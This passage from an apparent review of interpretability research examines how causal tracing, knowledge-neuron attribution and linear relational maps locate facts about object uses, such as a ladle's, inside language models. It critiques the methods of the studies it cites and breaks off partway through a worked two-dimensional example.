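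*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, MLP layers had the main early effect and attention a secondary one. Choe and colleagues found that attention had the larger early effect in models including the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The difference may come from model size or from the details of the tracing. Both studies used CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of encyclopedic facts, so neither shows which component matters more for facts about what objects are used for.

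### Tracing true/false judgements

Gupta and colleagues asked whether commonsense judgements are also localized. They used causal tracing on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL as the models judged statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" to be "True" or "False". Because the prompt contains the whole statement, they could add noise to any part of it, and they ran separate experiments on the subject, the verb and the final noun. In "A ladle serves soup", these would be "ladle", "serves" and "soup".

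On the PEP3k statements, GPT-2 XL showed no clear causal pattern before fine-tuning, when its verdicts were little better than guesses. After fine-tuning on true/false labels, the effects grew much larger and became concentrated at the corrupted words in early layers. The effects were larger at the last corrupted token than at the first. These are the layers with the largest average indirect effect in the fine-tuned models:

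| Corrupted part | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Final noun | 12 | 12 |

Severed tracing again pointed to MLP layers, since freezing them clearly reduced the effect in early layers. The result was similar for encyclopedic facts, but the peak for the subject came later. In GPT-2 XL, it was at layer 15 for encyclopedic facts and layer 5 for commonsense ones. Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that early layers are especially important for commonsense predictions.

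That may be right, but more changed than the kind of knowledge. The question was now true/false, the model was fine-tuned, and many subjects were short common nouns such as "soil" and "tree". A short subject alone could produce an earlier peak, because the first few layers do not have to combine several tokens into a name. Tracing encyclopedic facts about one-token subjects, such as the capital of France, would help separate these explanations. If "France" also peaked near layer 5, the early peak would have more to do with subject length than with common sense.

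It is also hard to say where the model makes its judgement. The early peak appeared at the subject, the verb or the noun, depending on which one the researchers had corrupted with noise. This is to be expected, since a clean state can only repair the damage if it carries the missing information. The peaks show where the model processes each word on the way to a judgement, but not whether the association between soil and absorbing oil is stored at any of them.

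Statements about uses pose a further difficulty because they can stay plausible when noise obscures the subject. Adding noise to "ladle" turns "A ladle serves soup" into roughly "Something serves soup". The model may answer "True" with or without the noise, leaving almost no total effect to trace. The prompt "A ladle is used for" is less prone to this problem because it does not contain the answer.

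### Whether fine-tuning revealed or created the pattern

The contrast between the two versions of GPT-2 XL has two possible explanations. The original model may already have processed these facts in early MLP layers but been unable to output a judgment based on them. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism in those layers for judging statements.

The lack of a pattern in the original model is not evidence for either explanation. As Gupta and colleagues anticipated, a model that performs at chance in the clean run will also perform at chance in the corrupted run. If the probability of "True" is about 0.5 in both, the total effect is near zero and every layer will look unimportant, even if the model has stored the fact that soil absorbs oil.

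Much of the knowledge was probably there before fine-tuning. The statements used for tracing were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have answered them by memorising labels. It must have drawn on what it had learned about soil and oil in its original training, or on general patterns in which statements count as true. However, a simple preference for one label does not fully explain the model's failure before fine-tuning, because correcting the scores for each label's overall likelihood raised accuracy on PEP3k only to 52.94%.

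Other results from the same study show that editing weights at the verb can produce a strong causal effect there. When the researchers edited MLP weights at the verb to correct wrong judgements, the largest average indirect effect at the last verb token was 0.468 on the corrected statements. When they corrected the model by further fine-tuning instead, it was 0.200, and the pattern was similar to the one before correction. The comparison does not show what the initial fine-tuning did, because both models had already gone through it.

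A better test would trace the same knowledge in the original model using a format it can handle. Ordinary GPT-2 XL may be able to complete "A ladle is used for" even if it cannot judge "A ladle serves soup". If the causal effects for these completions peaked in the same early MLP layers as those for the fine-tuned model's true/false judgements, fine-tuning would probably have revealed an existing pattern. If they peaked near layer 15, the early peaks would look more like a product of the true/false task. A control experiment could fine-tune another copy on arbitrary labels, such as "True" for a random half of the statements, and trace the statements it memorised, since early peaks in that model could not reflect common sense.

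### Corrupting the relation

Most tracing adds noise to the subject, so it shows how information about the subject moves through the model. The relation words "is used for" also matter, because they indicate that the model should give the ladle's use rather than its material or location. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the relation tokens instead, using GPT-2 XL and 1,207 encyclopedic statements.

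Restoring early layers at the relation tokens had a large effect, as did restoring middle-layer attention outputs at the last corrupted token. In severed tracing, freezing the MLP layers made a clear difference in the early and middle layers, while freezing attention mattered at layers 10 to 20. Wei and colleagues concluded that attention layers store relational knowledge alongside MLP layers.

The results support a role for attention, but they don't establish that attention stores the facts. Attention moves information between positions, so restoring a clean attention output may simply bring back information about the relation that the noise had removed. That would raise the probability of the answer even if the attention weights stored no facts. The scoring is also hard to interpret. The formula measures the probability of the relation, but the noise is on the relation's tokens in the prompt,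 so it is unclear whether the model was predicting the relation or the usual answer.

In the ladle prompt, the relation ends with "for", which is also the last token. Late layers at "for" would have a large effect just because the model produces its answer there, so only the early and middle layers could show how the model processes the relation. A longer prompt such as "A ladle is used for the purpose of" would separate the relation's key words from the final position.

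### Tracing answers longer than a word

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* adapts causal tracing to whole phrases with a method called Knowledge Localization for Free-Text, which adds noise to everything before the relation. For example, in the prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to", the first clause counts as the subject, and the target answer is "live happily ever after".

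After restoring a state, the method lets the model generate text. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 (8B) each rate how similar the text is to the target answer, and the average of the two ratings replaces the probability:

$$P_{\ell} = \frac{S_{\ell}^{\text{GPT-4}} + S_{\ell}^{\text{LLaMA-3}}}{2}$$

To separate common sense from knowledge about particular people, the researchers also replaced "PersonX" with several names and kept only the locations that all the versions shared. They then traced 100 facts for each of 23 relations, 2,300 in total, and recorded the three highest-scoring layers for each. Because these layers were widely scattered, especially the attention layers, the paper concludes that commonsense knowledge is dispersed.

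Choosing three layers per fact makes this conclusion less secure. The procedure returns three layers even when the scores are almost equal everywhere, in which case the choice would be close to random. Pooling the results also hides whether each fact depends on a few layers, which differ from fact to fact, or on the whole network, because a hundred facts of either kind would look equally scattered. If each depends on a few layers, a researcher could still find the ones that matter for the ladle's use, but could not infer them from the layers found for other tools. Showing individual facts' scores across all layers would distinguish the two cases.

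A second experiment, meant to confirm the result, used 1,150 encyclopedic and 1,150 commonsense facts to measure how much each layer changed the hidden state and the model's 50 most likely tokens. A similarity near zero between a layer's input and output means the layer made a large change. The paper first treats low similarity as a sign that the layer contributes most to recall, but later as a sign that it contributes little. Because these readings lead to opposite conclusions, the experiment does not provide independent support for the result.

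The corrupted subjects also differ between relations. For "are used to", the noise is applied to a short noun such as "ladle", but for most of the other relations it covers a clause about people and events. The pooled pattern may therefore reflect how models process descriptions of situations more than how they recall what objects are used for.

### Noise or another word

Random noise produces an input that did not occur in training. Replacing the subject with another subject produces an ordinary prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two kinds of corruption in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts about encyclopedic facts, restoring five MLP layers at a time.

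Noise produced a clear peak in the effect around layer 16 at the last subject token, close to the original result, while no peak stood out with replaced words. Across different window sizes, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replaced words, though in some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replaced words gave the sharper peak. This does not make the original finding false, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that it does, but they suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In a task that involved completing sentences with the right person's name, noise made one attention head look harmful even though earlier work had found it helpful, and the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared.

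The variations Meng and colleagues tried do not remove this concern, because they compared one kind of noise with another. Noise that matched the overall distribution of embeddings still gave usable traces. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation did too little damage for the indirect effects to be clear.

The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise removes nearly everything about the ladle, including the fact that it is a physical object. Replacing "ladle" with "broom" keeps the fact that it is a household tool, and replacing it with "whisk" keeps the fact that it is a kitchen utensil. With a replacement, restoring a state therefore measures only the information that separates the two objects. Comparing replacements could help test whether models infer uses from categories. If some layers matter when the replacement is a broom but not when it is a whisk, they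 probably supply the category. Layers that matter in both cases must supply something more specific to ladles. The replacement needs the same number of tokens as the original and a clearly different use, which rules out "spoon".

### Probabilities and windows

The choice of metric can also make a peak look sharper. A model converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with an exponential function, and most effects of restoring a state add up in logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probabilities therefore exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

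Suppose a corrupted run gives a correct use log odds of −4, and restoring either of two layers adds 2. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct use and the probability of everything else, so −4 is a probability of about 0.02. Restoring one layer raises the log odds to −2 and the probability to 0.12, while restoring both raises them to 0 and 0.50. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.10 for each layer alone and 0.48 for both together. In log odds, the joint effect is exactly twice the effect of either layer alone.

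Causal tracing results from windows of layers need careful interpretation. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of several MLP layers together gave a more pronounced peak than restoring them one by one and adding up the effects. A window also makes the location less precise. The MLP peak that Meng and colleagues report at layer 17 comes from a window spanning layers 13 to 22. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) uses five-layer windows by default, so its results for a given layer are not directly comparable with those from ten-layer windows.

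GPT-2's first MLP layer, layer 0, strongly affects the output in any task, so Zhang and Nanda disregarded the first three positions of their five-layer window. Gupta and colleagues found the verb peak in GPT-2 Large at layer 4, and a ten-layer window centred there would include layer 0. A study of ladles should therefore check that an early peak remains when the first MLP layer is left out.

When the corrupted prompt is made by replacing words, Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "serving" minus that of "sweeping" when "broom" replaces "ladle". They divide the change in this difference by its total change between the corrupted and clean runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. One pair of words is too narrow for an object with several uses. The log odds of the whole set of accepted answers would keep the advantages of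 the summed score without the distortion.

### What a restored state can show

Even when measured perfectly, the indirect effect in causal tracing shows only whether clean states are sufficient to restore the answer when put into a corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes this from testing whether states are necessary, which requires putting corrupted states into a clean run.

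Restoring a state and removing it can give conflicting evidence about whether it matters. Suppose information about the ladle's use reaches the end of the prompt by two routes, either of which is enough. Restoring one route would have a large effect, but removing it from an uncorrupted run would do no harm. This case is realistic, since Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of layers could often replace the first for encyclopedic facts. If the model instead needed both routes together, restoring one would achieve little, although removing either would ruin the answer. A flat trace for the ladle could therefore mean that several states have to work together, rather than that none of them matters.

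### Facts that differ from the average

An average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if many of the facts do not follow the pattern. The appendix of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* includes several exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last word, and for the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows". In another case, no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model's answer that the person played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt.

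Restoring MLP outputs at the location that worked best on average raised the probability of the right answer from 8.47% to 15.0%. Choosing the best window separately for each fact raised the average to 23.6%, close to the clean value of 27.0%. Picking the best of many windows inflates the 23.6% somewhat, but the result suggests that individual facts often depend on a few layers that differ from one fact to the next.

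Some of the variation comes from how the model reaches its answer. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) sorts correct predictions into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and general language modelling. For example, a model might know that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, or it might assume so because her name sounds Swedish. Tracing confirmed that middle MLP layers are important for exact recall, while the late MLP layers at the last token of the prompt were critical for heuristics and guesswork. Averaging tracing results over a dataset that mixes these cases will therefore describe none of them well.

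This matters for object uses because a model may be able to guess them. If it infers a ladle's use from the fact that a ladle is a kitchen utensil, the process might resemble the heuristics for names and depend on late MLP layers at "for". If it recalls the use itself, the middle layers at "ladle" should matter more. The comparison is only suggestive, because inferring a function from a category differs from judging nationality by the sound of a name. Researchers could test it by separately tracing objects whose use the model also gives for their category and objects like the ladle in the earlier invented example, whose accepted uses became much more likely once the prompt named it.

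### Facts the model barely knows

The total effect limits how much recovery a trace can show. For a prompt about the Space Needle, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 with noise, so full recovery would raise the probability by 0.922. If a model gave the accepted uses of a ladle a probability of only 0.15 in the clean run and 0.12 in the corrupted run, full recovery would raise it by only 0.03. Averaging many such facts would produce a faint, flat trace, and a reader could easily mistake weak knowledge for dispersed storage.

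*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adjusts for this by dividing each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact:

$$\text{normalized IE} = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In the first ladle example, restoring "ladle" after layer 5 would score 100 × 0.35 / 0.50 = 70%. Dividing by the total effect makes strong and weak facts easier to compare, but it magnifies errors in the weak ones. With a total effect of 0.03, a random fluctuation of 0.01 would count as 33% recovery.

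The same study found that traces tend to be sharper for facts that the model answers with more confidence, even after this adjustment. The study therefore also matched facts by their probability in the clean run when comparing diffusion models with ordinary ones. The peaks in the diffusion models were still weaker at every level of confidence, so low confidence could not explain the whole difference. A comparison of ladles with the Eiffel Tower needs the same matching, using the summed probability of all accepted uses. Without it, a flatter trace for ladles might only mean that the model was less confident.

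## Attributing a use to individual neurons

Causal tracing can point to a layer, but even in a small model like BERT-base, each of the 12 MLP layers has 3,072 units. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to find the few units in BERT-base that matter most for a given fact. On the key-value view, a unit's activation sets how much of its value vector the layer adds to the hidden state. Dai and colleagues looked for units whose activation raises the probability of the right answer, and called them knowledge neurons.

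### Scoring one unit

The researcher first runs the model on the prompt and records the unit's activation, $\bar{w}$. They then set the activation to zero and raise it back to $\bar{w}$ in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient, which is how steeply the probability of the right answer rises with the activation. The attribution score combines these gradients:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar{w}}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

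Here $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ is the probability of the right answer when the unit's activation is $\alpha\bar{w}$, and $m$ is the number of steps, which Dai and colleagues set to 20.

As an invented example, suppose a unit has an activation of 2.0 at the end of "A ladle is used for", and four steps give gradients of 0.02, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03 for "serving". The average gradient is 0.05, so the score is 2.0 × 0.05 = 0.10. If "serving" has a probability of 0.24, as in the earlier example, the unit accounts for about 0.10 of it. Using only the last gradient would give 2.0 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is too low because the unit's effect has started to level off by then.

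When only one unit changes, the exact integral equals the probability with the unit at its normal activation minus the probability with the unit at zero. The score therefore estimates how much switching off that unit would lower the probability.

When an object has several uses, a neuron's score for the set of accepted answers is the sum of its scores for each answer. A neuron that adds 0.10 to "serving" and subtracts 0.10 from "scooping" has a total score of zero. It affects which word the model picks, but not whether the model gives a correct use.

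Dai and colleagues kept every neuron that scored above 20% of the prompt's highest score. Some of these neurons would only help with grammar or phrasing, so the researchers repeated the procedure with paraphrases of the prompt and kept the neurons that most of the paraphrases shared. They started with a cut-off of 70% of the paraphrases and moved it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The small number of neurons is partly a result of this tuning, so it is not evidence that BERT stores each fact in a handful of neurons.

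### What the method found in BERT

The experiments covered 27,738 facts from ParaRel, a dataset that gives several wordings for each relation. All were encyclopedic facts, such as the capital of Ireland. The method found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

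Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so zeroing would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. When Dai and colleagues instead selected units by activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

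The zeroing result is partly expected, because the score already selects neurons that lower the answer's probability when switched off. Even so, the answer kept most of its probability when its knowledge neurons were zeroed. Doubling their activations is a more independent test, because it pushes the neurons beyond the range in which the method scored them.

Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing in GPT-2 pointed to middle layers at the subject. Part of the difference may arise because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. Neurons there could help express an answer the model had already retrieved elsewhere, and some may simply promote a particular word.

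To check what activates the neurons, the researchers collected sentences from the web. The average activation was 0.485 for sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.019 for sentences chosen only because they contained the subject. For Ireland and Dublin, a sentence that called Dublin the capital produced an activation of 6.36, while one that called it an iconic destination produced 1.27. The neurons therefore responded to more than the presence of the two names. However, BERT may have assigned "Dublin" a lower probability in the second sentence, and a neuron that only promotes the word "Dublin" might show the same difference.

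Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. This result shows that the value vectors can influence the output, but the same edit would work equally well on neurons associated with answer words.

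### Running the method on "used for"

Dai and colleagues expected their method to extend to other kinds of knowledge but did not test it on them. Applying it to the ladle first requires paraphrases that keep both the use and the answer word fixed, such as "A ladle is used for", "People use a ladle for" and "Cooks often use a ladle for". "The purpose of a ladle is to" has the same meaning, but the model should answer "serve" instead of "serving". Mixing the two forms would remove units that promote only one of them, so it is better to analyse the forms separately and compare the results.

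The next step is to see which of the neurons recur in related prompts. Researchers could score the ladle prompt for another use, "skimming", and then try another thing with the same use, such as a tureen, which is also for serving soup. A third comparison changes both, as in "A broom is used for" with the answer "sweeping". The last prompt should lead to the same word without stating what anything is for, as in "At noon, the waiter started", with "serving" as the answer. In the simplest cases, the neurons would recur as follows:

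| What the neuron represents | Ladle, "skimming" | Tureen, "serving" | Broom, "sweeping" | Waiter, "serving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing (ladle) | yes | no | no | no |
| The use (serving food) | no | yes | no | no |
| The relation (used for) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The answer word ("serving") | no | yes | no | yes |

A neuron that does not recur in any of these prompts would be the best candidate for the specific link between ladles and serving. The waiter prompt is an imperfect control because waiters do serve food. A prompt about serving a prison sentence would keep the word but change its meaning. A neuron for the ladle's use should also still matter when the answer is "dishing" instead of "serving".

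A neuron that recurs for whisks and spatulas but not for brooms may represent kitchen utensils, which would be consistent with a model that predicts an object's use from its category. The overlap that Dai and colleagues found between facts with the same relation is also ambiguous, because those facts can share an answer too. For instance, two facts about which continent a country is in may both have the answer "Asia". A study of uses should measure overlap separately for objects that share a use and objects that do not.

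The result also depends on which token the researcher examines. In a model that reads from left to right, neurons that detect "used for" can only activate after "ladle", while a neuron for the ladle itself is more likely to activate at "ladle".

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for neurons of this kind at the names of 200 well-known entities. For each entity, they used prompts about different relations, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked neurons by how strongly and consistently they activated. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities. For 131 of the 200 entities, multiplying this neuron's activation by a negative number damaged recall of facts about the entity without destabilising the model. Causal effects were weaker in the other six models.

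The same search could use the prompts "The shape of a ladle", "The material of a ladle" and "The purpose of a ladle". Yona and colleagues often found the same neuron when they changed an entity's spelling or language. A study of ladles should therefore include "soup ladle" and the word in other languages, to rule out a neuron that only detects the token. Finding a neuron for the concept would still not show where the model stores what a ladle is for, because suppressing that neuron might remove everything the model knows about ladles, including their shape and material.

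### Neurons for a whole relation

A relation might have its own neurons, which help the model recognise what kind of answer the prompt needs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They averaged each MLP unit's output over all the tokens in a prompt and measured how well this average separated prompts about one relation from prompts about others. For each relation, they set the outputs of the 3,000 best units to zero, about 0.4% of the MLP units in the smaller model. They then tested the model on 50 facts about subjects not used in the search.

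Accuracy fell on the new facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random units made little difference. Because the subjects were new, the damage could not come from neurons for individual subjects in the original prompts. Most of the relation neurons were in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues describe three properties:

- **Cumulative effect.** Zeroing more neurons damages more facts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 103 test prompts survived the loss of the top 1,000 neurons but failed when the researchers zeroed all 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 affected just 25 of them, so most of these failures depended on losing both groups together.
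- **Sharing across relations.** Neurons for one relation can matter for another. Zeroing those for a person's professional sport also damaged recall of playing positions. Some links were less obvious, such as the one between the constellations of stars and the continents of landmarks.
- **Interference.** Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improves recall of another. In the smaller model, accuracy on people's mothers rose when the researchers zeroed the neurons of five of the 11 other relations.

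None of the 12 relations resembles "used for". They cover companies' chief executives and headquarters, the locations of landmarks, people's parents, occupations, instruments and sports, the makers of products, and the constellations of stars. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about uses, but Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons. Zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while zeroing 50,000 still left accuracy on occupations at about 20%. "Used for" has very many possible answers, so its neurons should behave more like those for occupations.

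Repeating the experiment on uses would require different comparison prompts. If every "used for" prompt is about a tool and every other prompt is about a person or a company, the search may find neurons for tools rather than for the relation. Liu and colleagues found an overlap of this kind between the neurons for companies and those for companies' chief executives. Comparison prompts such as "A ladle is made of" would change the relation but keep the subject.

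### Removing everyday facts

The closest evidence on everyday facts comes from Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained a mask to remove parts of GPT-2, rather than scoring units one at a time. The training objective was to stop the model from predicting a chosen group of facts, preserve its predictions for other facts and ordinary text, and remove as little as possible. The target facts included three groups from the ConceptNet part of LAMA, centred on fruit, the sun and swimming. Each group had 36 to 40 facts from 12 to 15 relations, so the results do not isolate "used for".

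Averaged over seven groups of category facts, such as "a cafe is a restaurant", the masks removed 1.4% of the weights they could have removed. Perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, increased by 590.9 on the target facts and fell by 0.2 on the other facts. Masks that removed whole neurons instead of single weights separated the target facts from the others less cleanly, increasing perplexity by 715.9 on the target facts but also by 22.2 on the others. The masks covered only the upper half of the layers, so the experiment could not find anything the model stores in the lower half.

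Attribution to MLP neurons does not score attention weights. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* found signs of commonsense knowledge in both MLP and attention layers, so a short list of neurons for the ladle might leave out much of the mechanism.

### Word patterns or stored knowledge

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that knowledge neurons track patterns in how words occur and do not store facts. They applied the method of Dai and colleagues to grammatical agreement between words such as "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, one neuron appeared in 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another appeared in every pairing with "these" or "those". By the method's own measures, grammar was about as localized as encyclopedic facts, and the neurons for both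 were in the same top layers.

This alone doesn't refute the idea of stored facts, because the same kind of neuron could support both grammar and facts. Niu and colleagues found stronger evidence by zeroing the neurons. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which isn't plural but often occurs before plural nouns. The neuron seemed to follow word frequencies more closely than the grammatical rule. Zeroing the neurons also had a weak effect, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the right and wrong word.

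Niu and colleagues give another example, much closer to a fact about purpose. They edited MLP weights in GPT-2 XL so that it completed "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain", the model still answered "dentist", so the edit had changed an association with the word "toothache" rather than with the condition in general. They were editing weights, not testing knowledge neurons, but the result shows why a study of uses should include synonyms.

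The dispute partly depends on how much a neuron must do to count as storing knowledge. A neuron that connects "ladle" with "soup" could help the model give the right use even if the model learned the connection from how often the words appear together. The neuron would fail a stricter test if it also made "soup" more likely after "A ladle is not used for serving". Comparing its effect on that prompt with its effect on the same prompt without "not" would show whether the effect depends on what the sentence says about use or only on the association between the words.

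### Neurons that change with the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, questioned whether a fact has a fixed set of knowledge neurons at all. They identified the neurons separately for each paraphrase and calculated a consistency score:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons found for any paraphrase}}$$

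For example, if three wordings of the ladle fact produced 11 different neurons, and only one appeared for more than one wording, the score would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on encyclopedic facts from ParaRel, using three attribution methods. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts counted as inconsistent under all three methods. That figure depends on the threshold the researchers chose, and setting it automatically gave 70%. Even the facts classed as consistent had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19.

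Dai and colleagues' filter would hide this variation because it discards any neuron that too few paraphrases share. The neurons that remain may be only a small part of what the model uses for each wording. Erasing facts gave similar evidence. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of one paraphrase's neurons in LLaMA3-8B, the erasure scored 0.04 out of 1 on other wordings for inconsistent facts, compared with 0.30 for consistent ones. Zeroing the neurons for all the paraphrases raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

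Their explanation is that neurons belong to a particular query, and that attention selects which ones become active. Weakening the attention columns with the highest scores reduced the activity of the current query's neurons but barely changed the activity of neurons for other paraphrases. This result also fits a simpler account, in which different wordings produce different hidden states, which then activate different keys. In either case, a neuron identified from a single prompt about a ladle may have little to do with how the model answers a reworded question.

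Chen and colleagues still used neurons, but chose them by average activation across paraphrases, with a penalty for variation, and used them to erase inconsistent facts. The score on other wordings rose from 0.04 to 0.30, while perplexity increased by 9%. Some neurons therefore carry over between wordings, but finding them requires several paraphrases. Researchers could use the same consistency score to compare facts about uses with encyclopedic facts, provided the two sets of paraphrases vary equally in wording and answer form.

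A newer replication, *Darkness Visible* (2026), applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one layer and found the same eight neurons in at least 16 of them, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. The rise is odd, since zeroing any one neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. It may come from interactions between the neurons or from differences in how the replication calculated the scores. With so few prompts and only one layer, the result justifies checking for neurons that recur across unrelated prompts, but it does not show that all knowledge neurons are of this kind.

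### Features in place of neurons

One explanation for the weak and inconsistent effects is that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated patterns. The features of a sparse autoencoder may avoid this problem, since each can draw on many neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the consistency study, compared features with neurons using encyclopedic facts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Removing the most active features from the hidden state after the MLP layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Features also stayed mostly inactive for unrelated facts, while neurons often responded to them.

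The comparison favours features partly because they come from the hidden state after an MLP layer, which also contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added. Removing a feature there can therefore remove information that the MLP neurons never held. Features from the MLP activations are a fairer match, and their effect was only slightly smaller than that of the hidden-state features, so they still had a clear advantage over neurons. An autoencoder also only approximates the state it replaces, and errors in the approximation could account for some of the damage.

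Newer work also strengthens the case for neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. When the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. The group that controls agreement is much larger than the two to five neurons per fact in BERT, so a search for the ladle's use should not assume such a small number in advance.

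Some neurons that appear to mix unrelated patterns may be generalising across related ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Cammarata that this explains much of the apparent mixing. For example, a neuron that responds to ladles, shovels and cupped hands might seem inconsistent to a researcher expecting a neuron for kitchen utensils, but all three can scoop. Testing the neuron on a prompt that describes an unfamiliar scoop without naming it would show whether the neuron represents the action or just a few familiar words.

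## Testing whether a linear map recovers the use

Causal tracing and neuron attribution are used to find the parts of a model that matter for a fact. Other researchers study how complicated the computation from subject to answer is. By the middle layers, the hidden state at "ladle" may already contain information about serving soup, which the remaining layers have to turn into the word "serving". Those layers include attention, MLP units and normalisation, so the computation could be very complicated. But if one matrix and one constant vector could replace it for ladles, brooms and scissors, the model would have a simple, shared way of reading out uses. This would not show where the model stores the uses, because the matrix and vector replace all the computation between the subject's hidden state and the output.

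In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix, so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gave roughly the answer's vector. They called this a linear relational embedding (LRE). In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary language models, which were not trained to do this, do something similar.

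### Fitting the map

Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the subject after some chosen layer, and $o$ the last-layer state from which the model predicts the answer. For a fixed relation, the rest of the model acts as a function $F$ that turns $s$ into $o$. This function is not linear, but close to a given subject $s_0$ a linear approximation works:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$$

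$J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. In GPT-J, both states have 4,096 numbers, so $J$ has nearly 17 million entries.

An approximation built around a ladle need not work for a broom. Hernandez and colleagues therefore averaged over eight example subjects:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right] \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

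The prompt for each example began with the other seven facts, to show what kind of answer was expected. The method requires no training because all the numbers come from the model's own computation. This is an advantage because a trained classifier might learn the relation from its training data even if the language model does not represent it that way.

The factor $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating how much $o$ changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues measured four relations and found that the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as $W$ predicted. They link this to layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states. For GPT-J, they set $\beta$ to 2.25 for every relation.

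### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. In the subject's state, the first number is high for hollow things and the second for sharp things. In the final state, the first number is the score for "serving" and the second is the score for "cutting". The map is based on two examples, a scoop and a knife, and all the values are invented:

| | Scoop | Knife |
|---|---|---|
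| Subject state $s$ | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Model's final state $F(s)$ | (9, −1) | (1, 3) |
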